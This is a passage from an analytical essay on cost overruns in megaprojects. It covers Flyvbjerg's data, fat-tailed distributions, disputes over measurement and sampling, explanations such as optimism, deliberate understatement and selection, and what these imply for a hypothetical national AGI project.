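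| Project type | Mean cost overrun | Fat tail? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear waste storage | 238% | Yes |
| Olympic Games | 157% | Yes |
| Nuclear power | 120% | Yes |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% | Yes |
| IT | 73% | Yes |
| Defense | Not quoted | Yes |
| Aerospace | Not quoted | Yes |
| Fossil-fuel power | 16% | No |
| Wind power | 13% | No |
| Electricity transmission | 8% | No |
| Solar power | 1% | No |

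None of these accounts gives the averages for defense and aerospace, the two types closest to a state technology program. Friedemann's extracts rank the types by how extreme their worst overruns are, with defense seventh and aerospace ninth. The averages in the table are on the low side because the book leaves out inflation and measures overruns from an estimate made just before the go-ahead. Some would be several times higher if measured from early estimates.

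The strategy+business review *Why do large projects go over budget?* gives 62 percent as the mean overrun for megaprojects in general, but that figure is probably the mean for a single type of project. In the book, it appears in an example of someone who expects an overrun close to the mean. An average that mixes solar farms with nuclear waste stores would be of little use for planning either. Flyvbjerg advises starting from the average for one's own type of project.

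### Fat tails

The mean can be misleading even within one type of project. Heights follow a bell curve, in which most values are close to the average and extreme ones are very rare. Wealth does not, because a few people own millions of times more than the average person. Statisticians say that a distribution like wealth's has a fat tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve.

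The difference between a thin and a fat tail matters most for the worst outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that cost overruns followed a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 25 percent. About 1 project in 44 would overrun by more than 50 percent, but only about 1 in 32,000 by more than 100 percent. Now suppose that overruns followed a power law, the standard model of a fat tail. The chance of an overrun larger than x would be proportional to x^(−α) for a fixed α, so doubling x would divide the chance by 2^α. If α is 1.5 and 1 project in 44 again exceeds 50 percent, about 1 in 125 exceeds 100 percent. A planner could ignore the risk of a doubled budget under the bell curve, but under the power law budgets would double regularly.

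IT projects are the clearest real example of fat-tailed costs. Budzier and Flyvbjerg's *Overspend?* (2013) found that the typical public-sector IT project had no cost overrun, although it took 24 percent longer than planned. But 18 percent of projects went more than 25 percent over budget. If the spread of costs had been thin-tailed, nearly 99 percent would have cost between 30 percent less and 25 percent more than their budgets.

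The book gives a similar share for a higher threshold. Of all its IT projects, 18 percent overran by at least 50 percent, and their average overrun was 447 percent. Combining this with the overall mean of 73 percent gives the average for everyone else. The tail alone contributes 0.18 × 447, or about 80 points, which is more than the whole mean, so the other 82 percent of projects must have averaged about 9 percent under budget. The same calculation for the other two types with complete figures looks like this:

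| Project type | Share with overruns of 50% or more | Mean overrun of those projects | Mean overrun of the rest (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT | 18% | 447% | about −9% |
| Nuclear power | 55% | 204% | about 17% |
| Olympic Games | 76% | 200% | about 21% |

Nuclear plants and Olympic Games usually run far over budget. Most IT projects do fairly well, but a minority have ruinous overruns. The Manhattan Project's cost overrun of about 400 percent is close to the average for that minority, but probably well above the overrun of most projects in it, because a few extreme cases raise the average.

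Averages from fat-tailed data are also unstable, because a single disaster can move them. If 99 projects hit their budgets exactly and the hundredth is the Sydney Opera House, which went 1,400 percent over, the mean overrun is 14 percent. An earlier study, *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011), found a mean overrun of 27 percent among 1,471 IT projects, with one in six going over by an average of 200 percent. The book's mean is nearly three times as high. The samples differ in other ways, but a few more extreme cases would produce much of the gap.

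Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, analyzed 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 and concluded that the distribution of cost overruns follows a power law. They suggest this is because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one can cause a chain of problems in others. A computer simulation of such chains produced the same kind of distribution, which makes the explanation plausible but does not show that this happened in the actual projects.

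The projects in that sample cost $56.5 billion in total, an average of about $10.5 million each, so few of them can have been megaprojects. Applying the IT figures to a national computing program worth tens of billions of dollars is therefore a large extrapolation, and the sample provides no direct evidence about whether bigger projects have fatter or thinner tails.

A reserve based on the average will usually be either too big or far too small. Flyvbjerg recommends a reserve large enough to cover about 80 percent of possible outcomes. He told Barnard that covering the rest would tie up an irrational amount of money, so managers should look for the specific things that could cause an extreme overrun and prevent them.

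### What the database leaves out

All eight project types in the 2021 sample are construction. The book's 25 types are broader, but even its defense and aerospace categories are not lists of attempts to invent something. People who commission a bridge already know that bridges can be built. The main uncertainty for a program like the Manhattan Project in 1942 was whether the technology would work at all, and cost overruns, delays and first-year passenger numbers are not designed to measure that.

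Flyvbjerg and Bester needed either a final cost or a record of early benefits for every project, so their sample contains only finished projects. The IT sample has the same restriction. A program abandoned after ten years would appear in neither, however much it had spent. Flyvbjerg and Bester also warn that the sample omits projects that were proposed but never started, and they suspect that badly run projects are underrepresented because their owners don't release the data. They conclude that the true overruns are probably larger than the ones they report. The restriction to finished projects is more serious for estimating how often programs reach their goals, because the database omits abandoned programs, just as Wald's data omitted the aircraft that didn't return.

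Whether a project keeps to its budget and whether it achieves its goal are separate questions. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope took 19 years instead of the planned 12 and went 450 percent over budget, according to Flyvbjerg's book. It counts as a terrible overrun in his data, but it is now in space and doing what its builders wanted. Japan launched its Monju reactor project in 1983 to generate electricity while breeding new nuclear fuel. A fire shut the plant down in 1995, soon after builders had finished it, and the government closed it for good in 2016 after years of failed restarts. Monju produced practically no electricity, so it would have been a failure even if it had kept to its budget.

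The database is much more useful for forecasting a project's cost and schedule than its success. If projects that use familiar technology regularly cost more and take longer than planned, it would be surprising if a program to invent something did better, unless its sponsors padded the budget as Webb did. But in an emergency, a government may deliberately overspend to improve its chances, as the Army did when it paid for both uranium and plutonium. Such a program could have a worse overrun than a typical dam and still be more likely to reach its goal than a cheaper version of itself.

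Flyvbjerg compared starting a big project to entering a casino where the odds of winning are 0.5 percent, but he defined winning as meeting the budget, the schedule and the promised benefits all at once. An opponent of a national AI project who quoted that figure as the project's chance of building AGI would be making the same kind of mistake as an advocate who cites Apollo.

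## Disputes over how cost overruns are measured

Some researchers think the figures in Flyvbjerg's database are misleading even when quoted for the right purpose. They dispute the estimate his team measures overruns from, the way it gathered its projects, and the claim that projects with large overruns were probably not worth building.

### Which estimate to count from

In a hypothetical railway project, a minister announces a cost of $100 million. Two years later, parliament approves the railway on an estimate of $140 million. A contractor then signs for $180 million, and the government ends up spending $200 million.

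| Estimate used as the baseline | Amount | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| First announcement | $100 million | 100% |
| Decision to build | $140 million | 43% |
| Signed contract | $180 million | 11% |

All three percentages are correct because they compare costs with different starting figures. The contractor kept fairly close to the agreed price, but the railway cost 43 percent more than the estimate members of parliament had when they voted for it, and about twice the figure in the minister's speech.

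Managers tend to prefer a late baseline. In December 1999 the managers of two large Danish crossings, the Great Belt link and the Øresund link to Sweden, objected to the overruns that Flyvbjerg and his co-authors had calculated for the projects. Politicians had approved design changes after the decision to build, for instance to protect the environment, and the managers wanted to measure overruns from a budget that included those changes. *Megaprojects and Risk*, which published the calculations, rejects the later budget for much the same reason as Pickrell had, which is that it can't show whether the decision to build was informed.

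The managers' objection still has some force. If parliament added a $20 million station to the hypothetical railway after the vote, the original design cost $180 million, and its overrun was 29 percent, not 43. A single percentage combines cost increases on the original design with the cost of later improvements.

*Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) attacked the 2002 study of 258 transport projects from which the database grew. Among other things, it argued that measuring overruns from the decision to build could inflate them, and it recommended measuring from the signed contract instead. Flyvbjerg and thirteen co-authors replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018). They agreed that the contract is the right baseline for judging contractors, but they wanted to judge the decision to build. Flyvbjerg himself had measured from halfway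 through construction when he assessed whether a high-speed rail line in Hong Kong could finish within its remaining budget.

They also denied ever claiming that the decision to build was a general standard. That is hard to reconcile with *Megaprojects and Risk*, which calls it the internationally accepted standard for calculating cost overrun. The later position, that the baseline depends on the question, is easier to defend. Both sides accepted that no international standard fixes how detailed an estimate must be when a government decides to build. A parliament may vote on a sketch or on a nearly finished design, so the same railway could have a large overrun in one country and a small one in another.

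Even the date of the decision to build can be unclear. Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010), in *Cost Overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects*, distinguish the formal decision from the real one, when the parties commit to the project. The real decision sometimes comes earlier, when estimates are usually lower, so measuring from it usually gives a larger overrun. Flyvbjerg's team measures from the formal decision, so it considers its figures conservative.

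The Manhattan Project has no single decision to build that can serve as the baseline for measuring overruns, because Roosevelt approved it in two steps in 1942. A national AGI project that grew out of a series of contracts might have no clear decision to build, and its managers could then pick the baseline that suited them.

### The argument over sampling

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui called the conclusions of the 2002 study "akin to being fake news", and Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered with a list of 14 statistical errors. The result mattered outside universities because Flyvbjerg had advised the British Treasury. Forster (2018) reported in *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises* that the Treasury requires anyone promoting a government project to adjust its cost estimate for optimism bias, the sincere underestimation of cost, time and difficulty.

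According to the reply, the critics argued that 258 projects did not represent the world's transport projects and that the sample should have contained 383. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the size of a large population barely affects the sample size needed, so a pollster needs about as many respondents in Iceland as in the United States.

The critics' figure of 383 is close to the sample size that the usual formula gives for estimating a percentage to within five points at 95 percent confidence (1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384). The 2002 study found overruns in 86 percent of its 258 projects. If those projects had been drawn at random, the margin of error would be about four points, which is within the five-point limit.

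Flyvbjerg and colleagues did not draw their projects at random, and a larger sample would not fix that. They maintain that any properly drawn sample is large enough if its results are statistically significant. Significance makes luck an unlikely explanation for a result, but it doesn't show that projects with good cost records resemble projects without them.

The 2002 study had warned that its sample probably underrepresented bad projects, and Flyvbjerg and Bester later took the same view. Managers who do release their figures can also choose the estimate and the version of the final cost that make their project look best. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect.

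Selection can also exaggerate overruns, as some of the critics' evidence shows. They cited five studies of American state highways as earlier and larger than the 2002 study. Flyvbjerg and colleagues pointed out that three of the five did not yet exist when they wrote it. The average project in these studies cost between about $1 million and $5 million, compared with $349 million in their own sample. A Utah study deliberately included every project with an unusually large overrun, and a Florida study covered only projects that ran over. Flyvbjerg's team rejects such data, but a milder preference for troubled projects, for example among auditors deciding what to investigate, would be much harder to detect.

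Evidence from Australia was just as contested. The critics quoted a report by the Grattan Institute, a think tank, which found that most Australian transport projects came in close to their announced costs. The institute had two sets of data:

| Data | Projects | Share over budget | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected by the institute's researchers | 51 | 65% | 52% |
| Bought-in consultancy database | 542 | 34% | 24% |
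| Flyvbjerg's 2002 study, for comparison | 258 | 86% | 28% |

Most of the institute's findings came from the consultancy data. Its researchers mainly measured overruns from the award of the principal contracts, and they assumed no early overrun for the 68 percent of projects that lacked early cost data. They also removed 56 projects whose overruns were higher than any in their own set of 51. When costs are fat-tailed, removing such projects discards the cases that matter most, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues were right to object. The institute admitted that it might be understating overruns.

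The evidence most awkward for the critics came from an earlier study by Love and other co-authors. They found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian transport projects, or 95 percent, even though they counted from the signed contract. This supports the claim that overruns are common, but the two Australian sources are so far apart, at 34 and 95 percent, that neither can settle how common they are.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also accused Flyvbjerg's team of picking data to suit its conclusions. The team replied that the critics offered no evidence and that it had always included every project whose data it considered valid and reliable. Outsiders can't check how the team applied that rule without seeing the rejected data, and the database is not open. The team agrees that open data would be better but says its sources often insist on non-disclosure agreements. It also says that samples of 806 and then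 2,062 projects have replicated the 2002 results. The same group assembled those samples, which include the original projects, so they extend the first study rather than test it independently.

In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (2019), Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, now joined by Lavagnon Ika, disputed the use of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take and what it will cost, to explain overruns. They contended that the data behind this explanation rested on "methodological artifacts". Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era* (2019) that the critics had ignored 13 of the 14 errors and silently corrected the other. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui's accepted manuscript had recommended the standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty, which is a poor choice for fat-tailed data. Flyvbjerg criticized this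 recommendation in print, and the published version omitted it.

The reply also criticized a study of 161 projects in which Ika had relied on supervisors' ratings from 1 to 7. He counted 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success, so random ratings would make 57 percent of projects successes. Relying on supervisors' memories is probably a bigger weakness, because people tend to remember outcomes as better than they were.

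Flyvbjerg's side made the stronger statistical arguments. But neither side had a random sample, so the underlying question of whether projects with usable records resemble those without them remained unresolved.

### Whether an overrun means a bad project

Flyvbjerg and Bester also conclude from their figures that errors of this size probably lead governments to start projects whose costs exceed their benefits. An economist at the European Investment Bank, writing in a personal capacity, accepts that the forecasting errors occurred but disputes that conclusion.

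He objects that the published figures are all ratios. If each passenger's journey is worth w, a railway with Q passengers has benefits of wQ. Dividing actual benefits by forecast benefits cancels w, which lets the team put passengers and vehicles on one scale but removes any information about what the journeys were worth. At the average errors for rail, a railway with forecast benefits of twice its cost ends up with benefits below its cost, while one with forecast benefits of four times its cost ends up at 1.89 times its cost, which is still a good investment.

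He lists the conditions under which the ratios would match the error in a full cost-benefit analysis:

- The project costs nothing to operate and maintain.
- It has no effects outside the market, such as pollution or the economic damage done by the taxes that pay for it.
- Market prices reflect what things are worth to society.
- Benefits to users are proportional to use, so that an error in forecasting one is an equal error in forecasting the other.
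- Use stays at its first-year level for the project's whole life, or benefits grow just fast enough to offset the discount that economists apply to later years.
- Nobody except the users benefits.

Running costs and wider benefits could cancel out, but few real projects would meet all the conditions. Flyvbjerg and Bester had defended part of their method in advance by arguing that wider benefits, such as higher property values near a station, must be roughly proportional to traffic, so a forecast that overestimates traffic overestimates them too. This supports their claim that forecasts are too optimistic, but it doesn't show that the projects lost money.

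The economist ran simulations to see how the errors might affect the value of projects. He gave each project a life of 25 years and applied the average cost overrun and benefit shortfall from the database. In each of 1,000 runs, he randomly drew a discount rate between 4 and 10 percent and a forecast first-year benefit between 10 and 50 percent of the forecast construction cost. The average project lost money in 12.5 percent of the runs. Using the errors for bus rapid transit, the worst-performing type, raised the share to 49 percent, but the database has only six such projects.

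These percentages do not measure the share of real projects that lose money, because the simulations omit running costs and use the same average errors in every run. The fixed errors leave out the differences between projects, including the disasters in the fat tail.

The results depend heavily on the range from which the economist draws the first-year share, 10 to 50 percent, which he calls somewhat arbitrary. Within each run, value rises in a straight line with that share. If an eighth of the runs lose money, the break-even share must average about 15 percent, an eighth of the way up the range. Had he drawn from 5 to 25 percent instead, about half the runs would lose money, because 15 percent is the middle of that range. He concedes that long-lived infrastructure may well have shares below 10 percent. His simulations therefore show that projects can be worthwhile despite large forecasting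 errors. They are not evidence that most projects are worthwhile, and he doesn't claim that they are.

### Rejected proposals and canceled programs

Flyvbjerg and Bester admit that leaving out proposals that governments never approved could create the appearance of bias even if every estimate were honest.

Suppose every proposal would actually cost $100 million, and estimators, who err equally in both directions, put a third of them at $75 million, a third at $100 million and a third at $125 million. The government approves only those estimated at $100 million or less. Half of the approved projects then overrun by 33 percent and half match their estimates, so the average overrun is 17 percent. The government never builds the proposals estimated at $125 million, which would have come in below their estimates.

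This selection effect weakens one of the arguments in the 2018 reply. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reasoned that honest mistakes would produce about as many overestimates as underestimates, so something else must explain the excess of underestimates. But among projects selected for approval, honest mistakes also skew toward underestimates. Selection probably does not explain the overruns entirely, since an average as large as the 85 percent for dams would require estimates to vary enormously. The cause hardly matters for forecasting the cost of an AI project, because a project that wins approval will have been selected in the same way as those in the sample.

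Unlike rejected proposals, canceled programs were started, so leaving them out of the data is like ignoring the bombers that did not return in Wald's analysis. Flyvbjerg and Bester consider their results conservative, but whether they would remain so with canceled research programs included depends on how one scores those programs.

If a government approves a program at $10 billion and cancels it after spending $4 billion, comparing spending with the estimate gives an underrun of 60 percent. Including many such programs would lower the average overrun, which would mean the published averages are too high. But if the plan had allowed $2 billion for the work completed by that point, and engineers now expected the whole program to cost $25 billion, the overrun would be 100 percent on the completed work and 150 percent on the projected total. On those measures, the published averages would still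 be conservative, meaning that they understate overruns, as long as governments mostly cancel programs because their costs are rising. Governments also cancel programs because a war ends or a new government has other priorities.

The claim is safer for benefits. A canceled program never reaches its first year of operation, so it delivers none of its forecast benefits, and including it can only lower the average. If one project in ten were canceled, Flyvbjerg and Bester's average of 94 percent of forecast benefits would fall to about 85 percent.

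Cancellations could distort measured success rates even more. If a government starts 100 research programs, cancels 40 and finishes 60, of which 45 succeed, the success rate is 75 percent among finished programs but only 45 percent among all those started. Some of the 40 may have been sensible bets that the government stopped cheaply once the idea proved unworkable, but they still failed to reach their goals. Correcting the rate requires the number of cancellations, which a sample of finished projects doesn't include.

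## Why big projects are approved on wrong forecasts

Researchers disagree about the size of the average overrun, but approved projects clearly cost more than forecast much more often than they cost less. This can happen in at least three ways. Forecasters may sincerely expect the work to go better than it will, which is optimism bias. They may knowingly understate the cost to win approval, which is strategic misrepresentation. Or they may make honest mistakes in both directions, and the government may mostly approve the proposals with underestimated costs, which is selection.

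How to improve forecasts depends on why they are wrong. Outside advice may correct a planner who is too optimistic, but it is less likely to help when the planner is lying and already knows the forecast is wrong.

### Sincere optimism

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's belief that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects have run late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) gives the example of academics who carry home a full briefcase every Friday, although they have never got past the first job or two on any earlier weekend.

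They tested the fallacy on 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing their honors theses. Each student predicted when the thesis would be ready and also gave best-case and worst-case dates. The course coordinator recorded when the students handed in their theses.

| Prediction | Average number of days | Share of students who finished in that time |
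|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | |

Fewer than half the students finished even by their worst-case date. The average actual completion time is too low, because it leaves out four students who still had not finished when the researchers closed their records two semesters later. Still, students who predicted longer times generally took longer (correlation 0.77).

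In later experiments the same researchers asked students to think aloud while predicting. The students mostly described how they would do the task and paid little attention to how long earlier tasks had taken. When they did explain past delays, they tended to blame outside events that were unlikely to recur. The bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the prediction. People who predicted how long someone else would take overestimated the time.

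In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, a study of 258 transport projects, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) doubted that optimism could explain much, because they thought it implausible that a whole profession could fool itself for 70 years without learning. But experience does not reliably correct optimism. Students in a survey by Buehler and colleagues said they had finished about two thirds of their previous projects later than they expected, yet this had not improved their predictions. The same paper cites a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long it would take to overhaul equipment in power stations. Still, student projects are very different from large construction projects, and Flyvbjerg (2009), in *Survival of the Un-fittest*, is right that most experiments on optimism use simple tasks and no professionals.

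### Uniqueness bias

People can stay optimistic despite the results of earlier projects if they believe that their own project has no precedent and that those results don't apply to it. This belief is called uniqueness bias.

Flyvbjerg illustrates this with a story from Kahneman, who belonged to a team writing a new high-school curriculum in Israel. The members each wrote down how long they thought the job would take, and their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall similar teams. He said that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He could think of nothing that made the present team better, and he thought it slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

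The expert knew all this when he wrote down his first estimate, but he hadn't applied it to his own team. The 40 percent failure rate also matters, because people who ask how late a project will be often forget to ask whether it will finish at all.

Some projects are unusual, and Flyvbjerg accepts that suitable comparisons are harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. But earlier projects can be informative even if none was the same. The forum essay *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking how long similar projects took and ignoring every special reason why this one should be quicker. Reference class forecasting does roughly the same with statistics.

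### Deliberate understatement

The best evidence of deliberate understatement comes from people who admitted it. In the 1980s Martin Wachs, a scholar of urban planning, interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on US public transport projects. Many told him they had to "cook" forecasts until the numbers satisfied their superiors. One planner had repeatedly raised the passenger forecasts and lowered the cost estimates for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the finished project cost more and carried fewer people than forecast, the politician told the press that he had relied on his staff and that they seemed to have made a big mistake.

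Flyvbjerg published similar interviews from Britain with the consultancy Cowi in 2004. One planner said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", and explained that high costs reduced the chance of national funding. Another said that it was "all about passing the test" of approval. Consultants agreed that appraisals focused on benefits and said that clients wanted this.

Cities competing for a limited pot of money have a motive to underestimate costs, since a city that submits an honest estimate may lose to one that doesn't. Some planners also told Wachs that they set budgets low for the public's good, because contractors would spend whatever the budget allowed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reject this defense because a low estimate makes a project look better than it is, which may lead the government to build it instead of something more useful.

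These interviews show that some planners lie, but not how many. Wachs described most of his evidence as circumstantial, yet he suggested that the abuse was "nearly universal". The British interviews repeated his finding with different people, though Flyvbjerg had been his doctoral student. The 2002 paper's abstract states that lying is the best explanation of the underestimates, but its introduction does not claim final proof, which it says would require interviews with forecasters from a large number of projects.

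### Selection without optimism or lying

Even when estimates are honest, approving only the projects that look cheapest leads to overruns, and they grow as the government approves fewer projects. Suppose five projects would each cost 100, and honest estimators put them at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. If the government approves the two with the lowest estimates, the average overrun is about 18 percent. If it approves only the lowest, the overrun is 25 percent.

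Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. When several bidders guess the value of the same item, the one who guesses highest wins and, on average, pays too much.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, prove that this bias appears whenever uncertain estimates influence which projects go ahead, even if other considerations matter too. They simulated its size using 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for places in a Swedish investment plan, treating the published costs and benefits as the true ones. They added random errors that averaged zero, then selected the 100 projects with the best estimated ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the average overrun among the chosen projects was about 15 percent. At 50 percent, it was around 30 percent, slightly more than the 28 percent in the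 2002 study. The simulation shows that selection could produce overruns of the usual size, but it can't establish that selection caused the actual overruns, because nobody has measured how large honest errors are.

In Flyvbjerg's account, which he calls "survival of the un-fittest", promoters understate costs and overstate benefits, governments fund whatever looks best on paper, and those projects have the largest overruns. For example, an honest sponsor might correctly forecast that a project will cost 100, while a rival forecasts 90 for an equally useful one that will cost 130. A government looking for the cheaper project picks the second, which then overruns its forecast by 44 percent.

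The phrase overstates the general case. Eliasson and Fosgerau show that if better projects tend to get better estimates, approved projects are better on average than projects picked at random, however noisy the estimates are. The worst projects would be approved only if their sponsors exaggerated much more than everyone else. Raising the standard for approval selects better projects, though on average they fall further short of their forecasts.

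### Evidence that could separate the causes

Overruns alone can't identify their cause. The table shows what one would expect to find if each mechanism were the only one at work.

| Evidence | Sincere optimism | Deliberate understatement | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved projects overrun on average | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rejected proposals also had estimates that were too low | Yes | Yes | No, too high on average |
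| Planners privately expected a higher cost | No | Yes | No |
| Overruns are larger where more projects compete | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |

The 2002 paper relied mainly on the evidence in the first row. The 2018 reply to Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui used it again, five years after Eliasson and Fosgerau showed that selection alone would produce it. Eliasson and Fosgerau say they refute Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion, since promoters may well have lied.

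Flyvbjerg's team also argued that forecasts would have improved over time if the errors were honest. It found no significant trend among the 111 projects with a known year of decision. But selection would keep producing overruns as long as the honest errors stayed the same size, and the results are so scattered that a test on 111 projects could easily miss a modest improvement.

Rail projects had larger cost overruns than road projects on average. One suggested reason is that American states receive most highway money by formula, so they have less need to make a road look cheap, whereas large rail projects more often have to win a vote. This fits deliberate understatement and selection equally well, because stiffer competition strengthens both.

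Rejected proposals would give a much better test, but nobody learns what they would have cost because they are never built. A government could pay independent engineers to estimate them again, though a traffic forecast alone can cost several hundred thousand euros for the largest projects. To tell lying from optimism, a researcher would need to know what the planners believed at the time.

The Channel Tunnel shows how hard it is to tell deception from sincere optimism. Its 1987 prospectus for investors described 10 percent as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but construction went 80 percent over budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this deception because the prospectus presented a best case as the likely one. The directors may have believed the forecast, though. Apollo's engineers also assumed at first that everything would work every time, and they are not accused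 of lying. It is similarly unclear whether NASA believed its later forecasts of how often the Space Shuttle would fly.

### Changes of scope

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui consider "error or lie" a false dichotomy. They attribute overruns mainly to changes in what the project includes and to the complexity of building it. The planners of the Los Angeles Blue Line, for example, added safer crossings, better sidewalks, new fences and improvements to nearby streets after they had settled on a design.

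The 2002 paper's answer to this was that promoters use "salami tactics", leaving out parts they know a project will need and adding them slice by slice once it is too late to stop. In 2018 Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued more broadly that scope changes do cause overruns but are not the root cause, because planners underestimate such changes in project after project. They also denied ever having presented delusion and deception as alternatives, and quoted their own earlier statement that the two are complementary. This fairly describes their later work, but the 2002 paper had rejected optimism as a primary cause, so this criticism of that paper was reasonable.

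The two sides can describe the same event differently. For example, Low's group at NASA left the Gemini flights out of its 1961 estimate for Apollo. One side could say that NASA later enlarged the program, and the other that the group had underestimated what a Moon landing required.

If changes in scope explain cost overruns, there must be a reason the changes nearly always add cost. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson 2024) addresses this question by following 292 Swedish investments through successive national plans. This avoids much of the selection problem because the sample isn't limited to projects that happened to keep good records. The average estimate rose 28 percent between early and late planning, but only about 7 percent between the final go-ahead and completion. A minority of projects with very large increases accounted for most of the rise.

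The government could have dropped a project at any of several stages, but it almost never did once the project was in the plan. Eliasson argues that this early commitment is the underlying problem. Planners have little reason to look for a cheaper design when nobody will cancel the expensive one, and towns or landowners whose cooperation they need can demand extras. Promoters also gain more from an early underestimate if the decision is effectively final. Eliasson works for both the Swedish Transport Administration and a university, so he is partly assessing his own agency, though his finding that early estimates are poor does not make it look good.

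Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui are probably right that much of the extra cost is added while the design is changing. They are less convincing if they mean that forecasters could not have allowed for it. Eliasson cites research finding that overruns fell sharply after Norway began to require outside reviews of early estimates. The reviews could not have reduced overruns if the causes were wholly unforeseeable.

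### An AI project in a race

A national AGI project justified by a race with a rival state would face all of these pressures, though secrecy and urgency would change how they work.

Forecasts for a state AI project would probably come from the companies and agencies that wanted to do the work, and people are most prone to the planning fallacy when they forecast their own projects. Outsiders tend to be less optimistic, but secrecy would exclude most of them. Because nobody has built AGI, forecasters would also be tempted by uniqueness bias, the belief that a project has no useful precedents. But an advocate who cites the Manhattan Project has already accepted that other programs are relevant, and can't dismiss the failed ones on the ground that AI has no precedent.

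Promoters might be less likely to deliberately understate the cost of an AI project than that of a railway. They understate costs because they are competing for money, and a frightened government may hand over money without much competition. Webb gave Kennedy a high figure for Apollo and still got his program. Promoters of an AI project would be more tempted to exaggerate its benefits, especially by overstating how close a rival was. Officials would judge the rival's progress from secret intelligence, and some of the people who had seen it might also run the project. They could also be honestly mistaken, as those who feared a German bomb were.

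A government choosing a laboratory to build AGI would probably give more weight to the promised date than to the price. Suppose that five laboratories bid and each would really need ten years. They estimate 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 years, which is right on average. A government in a hurry picks the laboratory that promised four years, and the work takes two and a half times as long as promised. Honest estimates for AGI must be far more scattered than estimates for a Swedish road, so the overrun could be far larger too. If the government had only one candidate and would approve it whatever the estimate, this effect would disappear.

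The project's scope would probably also grow. It would need more security if the rival tried to steal the models or sabotage the data centers, and the armed forces might ask for their own versions. It would be harder to cancel than a railway, because its sponsors could always say the rival was about to win.

An outside auditor with a security clearance could still check part of the budget by comparing the project's figures for chips, buildings and electricity with market prices. But no auditor could check the estimate of how much computing or research it would take to reach AGI, and the total cost depends mostly on that.

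## Hirschman's Hiding Hand and whether underestimating difficulty helps

A low estimate could help if an accurate one would have stopped a worthwhile project. When a new transit terminal in San Francisco ran about $300 million over budget, the city's former mayor Willie Brown defended it in a 2013 newspaper column. "If people knew the real cost from the start, nothing would ever be approved," he wrote, as Flyvbjerg recounts in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016).

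Brown was excusing an estimate that he said everyone had known was too low. In 1967, the economist Albert Hirschman had made a more respectable argument, in favor of sincere optimism. It is probably the best defense of starting a government crash program on an overly hopeful forecast.

### Hirschman's argument

Hirschman developed the idea after studying 11 projects that the World Bank had financed. His best-known case is the Karnaphuli paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, which opened in 1953 to pulp local bamboo. A few years later, the bamboo that supplied about 85 percent of the mill's raw material flowered, as it does only once every 50 to 70 years, and died. The dead stems fell apart on the way down the river, and new shoots would take years to grow.

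The managers first imported pulp, which was expensive. They then organized a network to collect bamboo from villages across the province, cut other timber, and began testing faster-growing species. Hirschman (1967), in *The principle of the hiding hand*, thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than its planners had designed. He generalized from such cases roughly as follows:

1. People cannot foresee their own inventiveness, so they leave it out of their plans.
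2. They would therefore refuse any task that plainly required it, including tasks they could manage.
3. They also fail to foresee many of a project's difficulties.
4. If the two errors are about the same size, they cancel out, and planners start a good project that an accurate forecast of its difficulties would have stopped.
5. By the time trouble appears, the planners have spent too much money and prestige to walk away, so they look hard for solutions.

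Hirschman called this the Hiding Hand, a play on Adam Smith's invisible hand. It works only if the difficulties appear late in a project. He compared two British colonial projects in East Africa that ran into similar financial difficulties. The authorities abandoned the Groundnut Scheme, a farming project, after a few years. At the Owen Falls hydroelectric station in Uganda, the electricity board already had a dam, so it built transmission lines and found new customers in Kenya and in smaller towns. Hirschman admitted that the dam's survival did not prove it had been a good investment.

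Hirschman also pointed out that missed opportunities are real losses, though less visible than failed projects. If a pessimistic forecast stops a good project, that project has no overrun and never enters a database like Flyvbjerg's, so critics of optimism also have a selection problem.

### Flyvbjerg's test

Flyvbjerg tested the principle by checking whether, when costs exceed their forecast, benefits typically exceed theirs by even more. In his public-works database, average costs were instead higher than forecast and average benefits lower for all eight project types.

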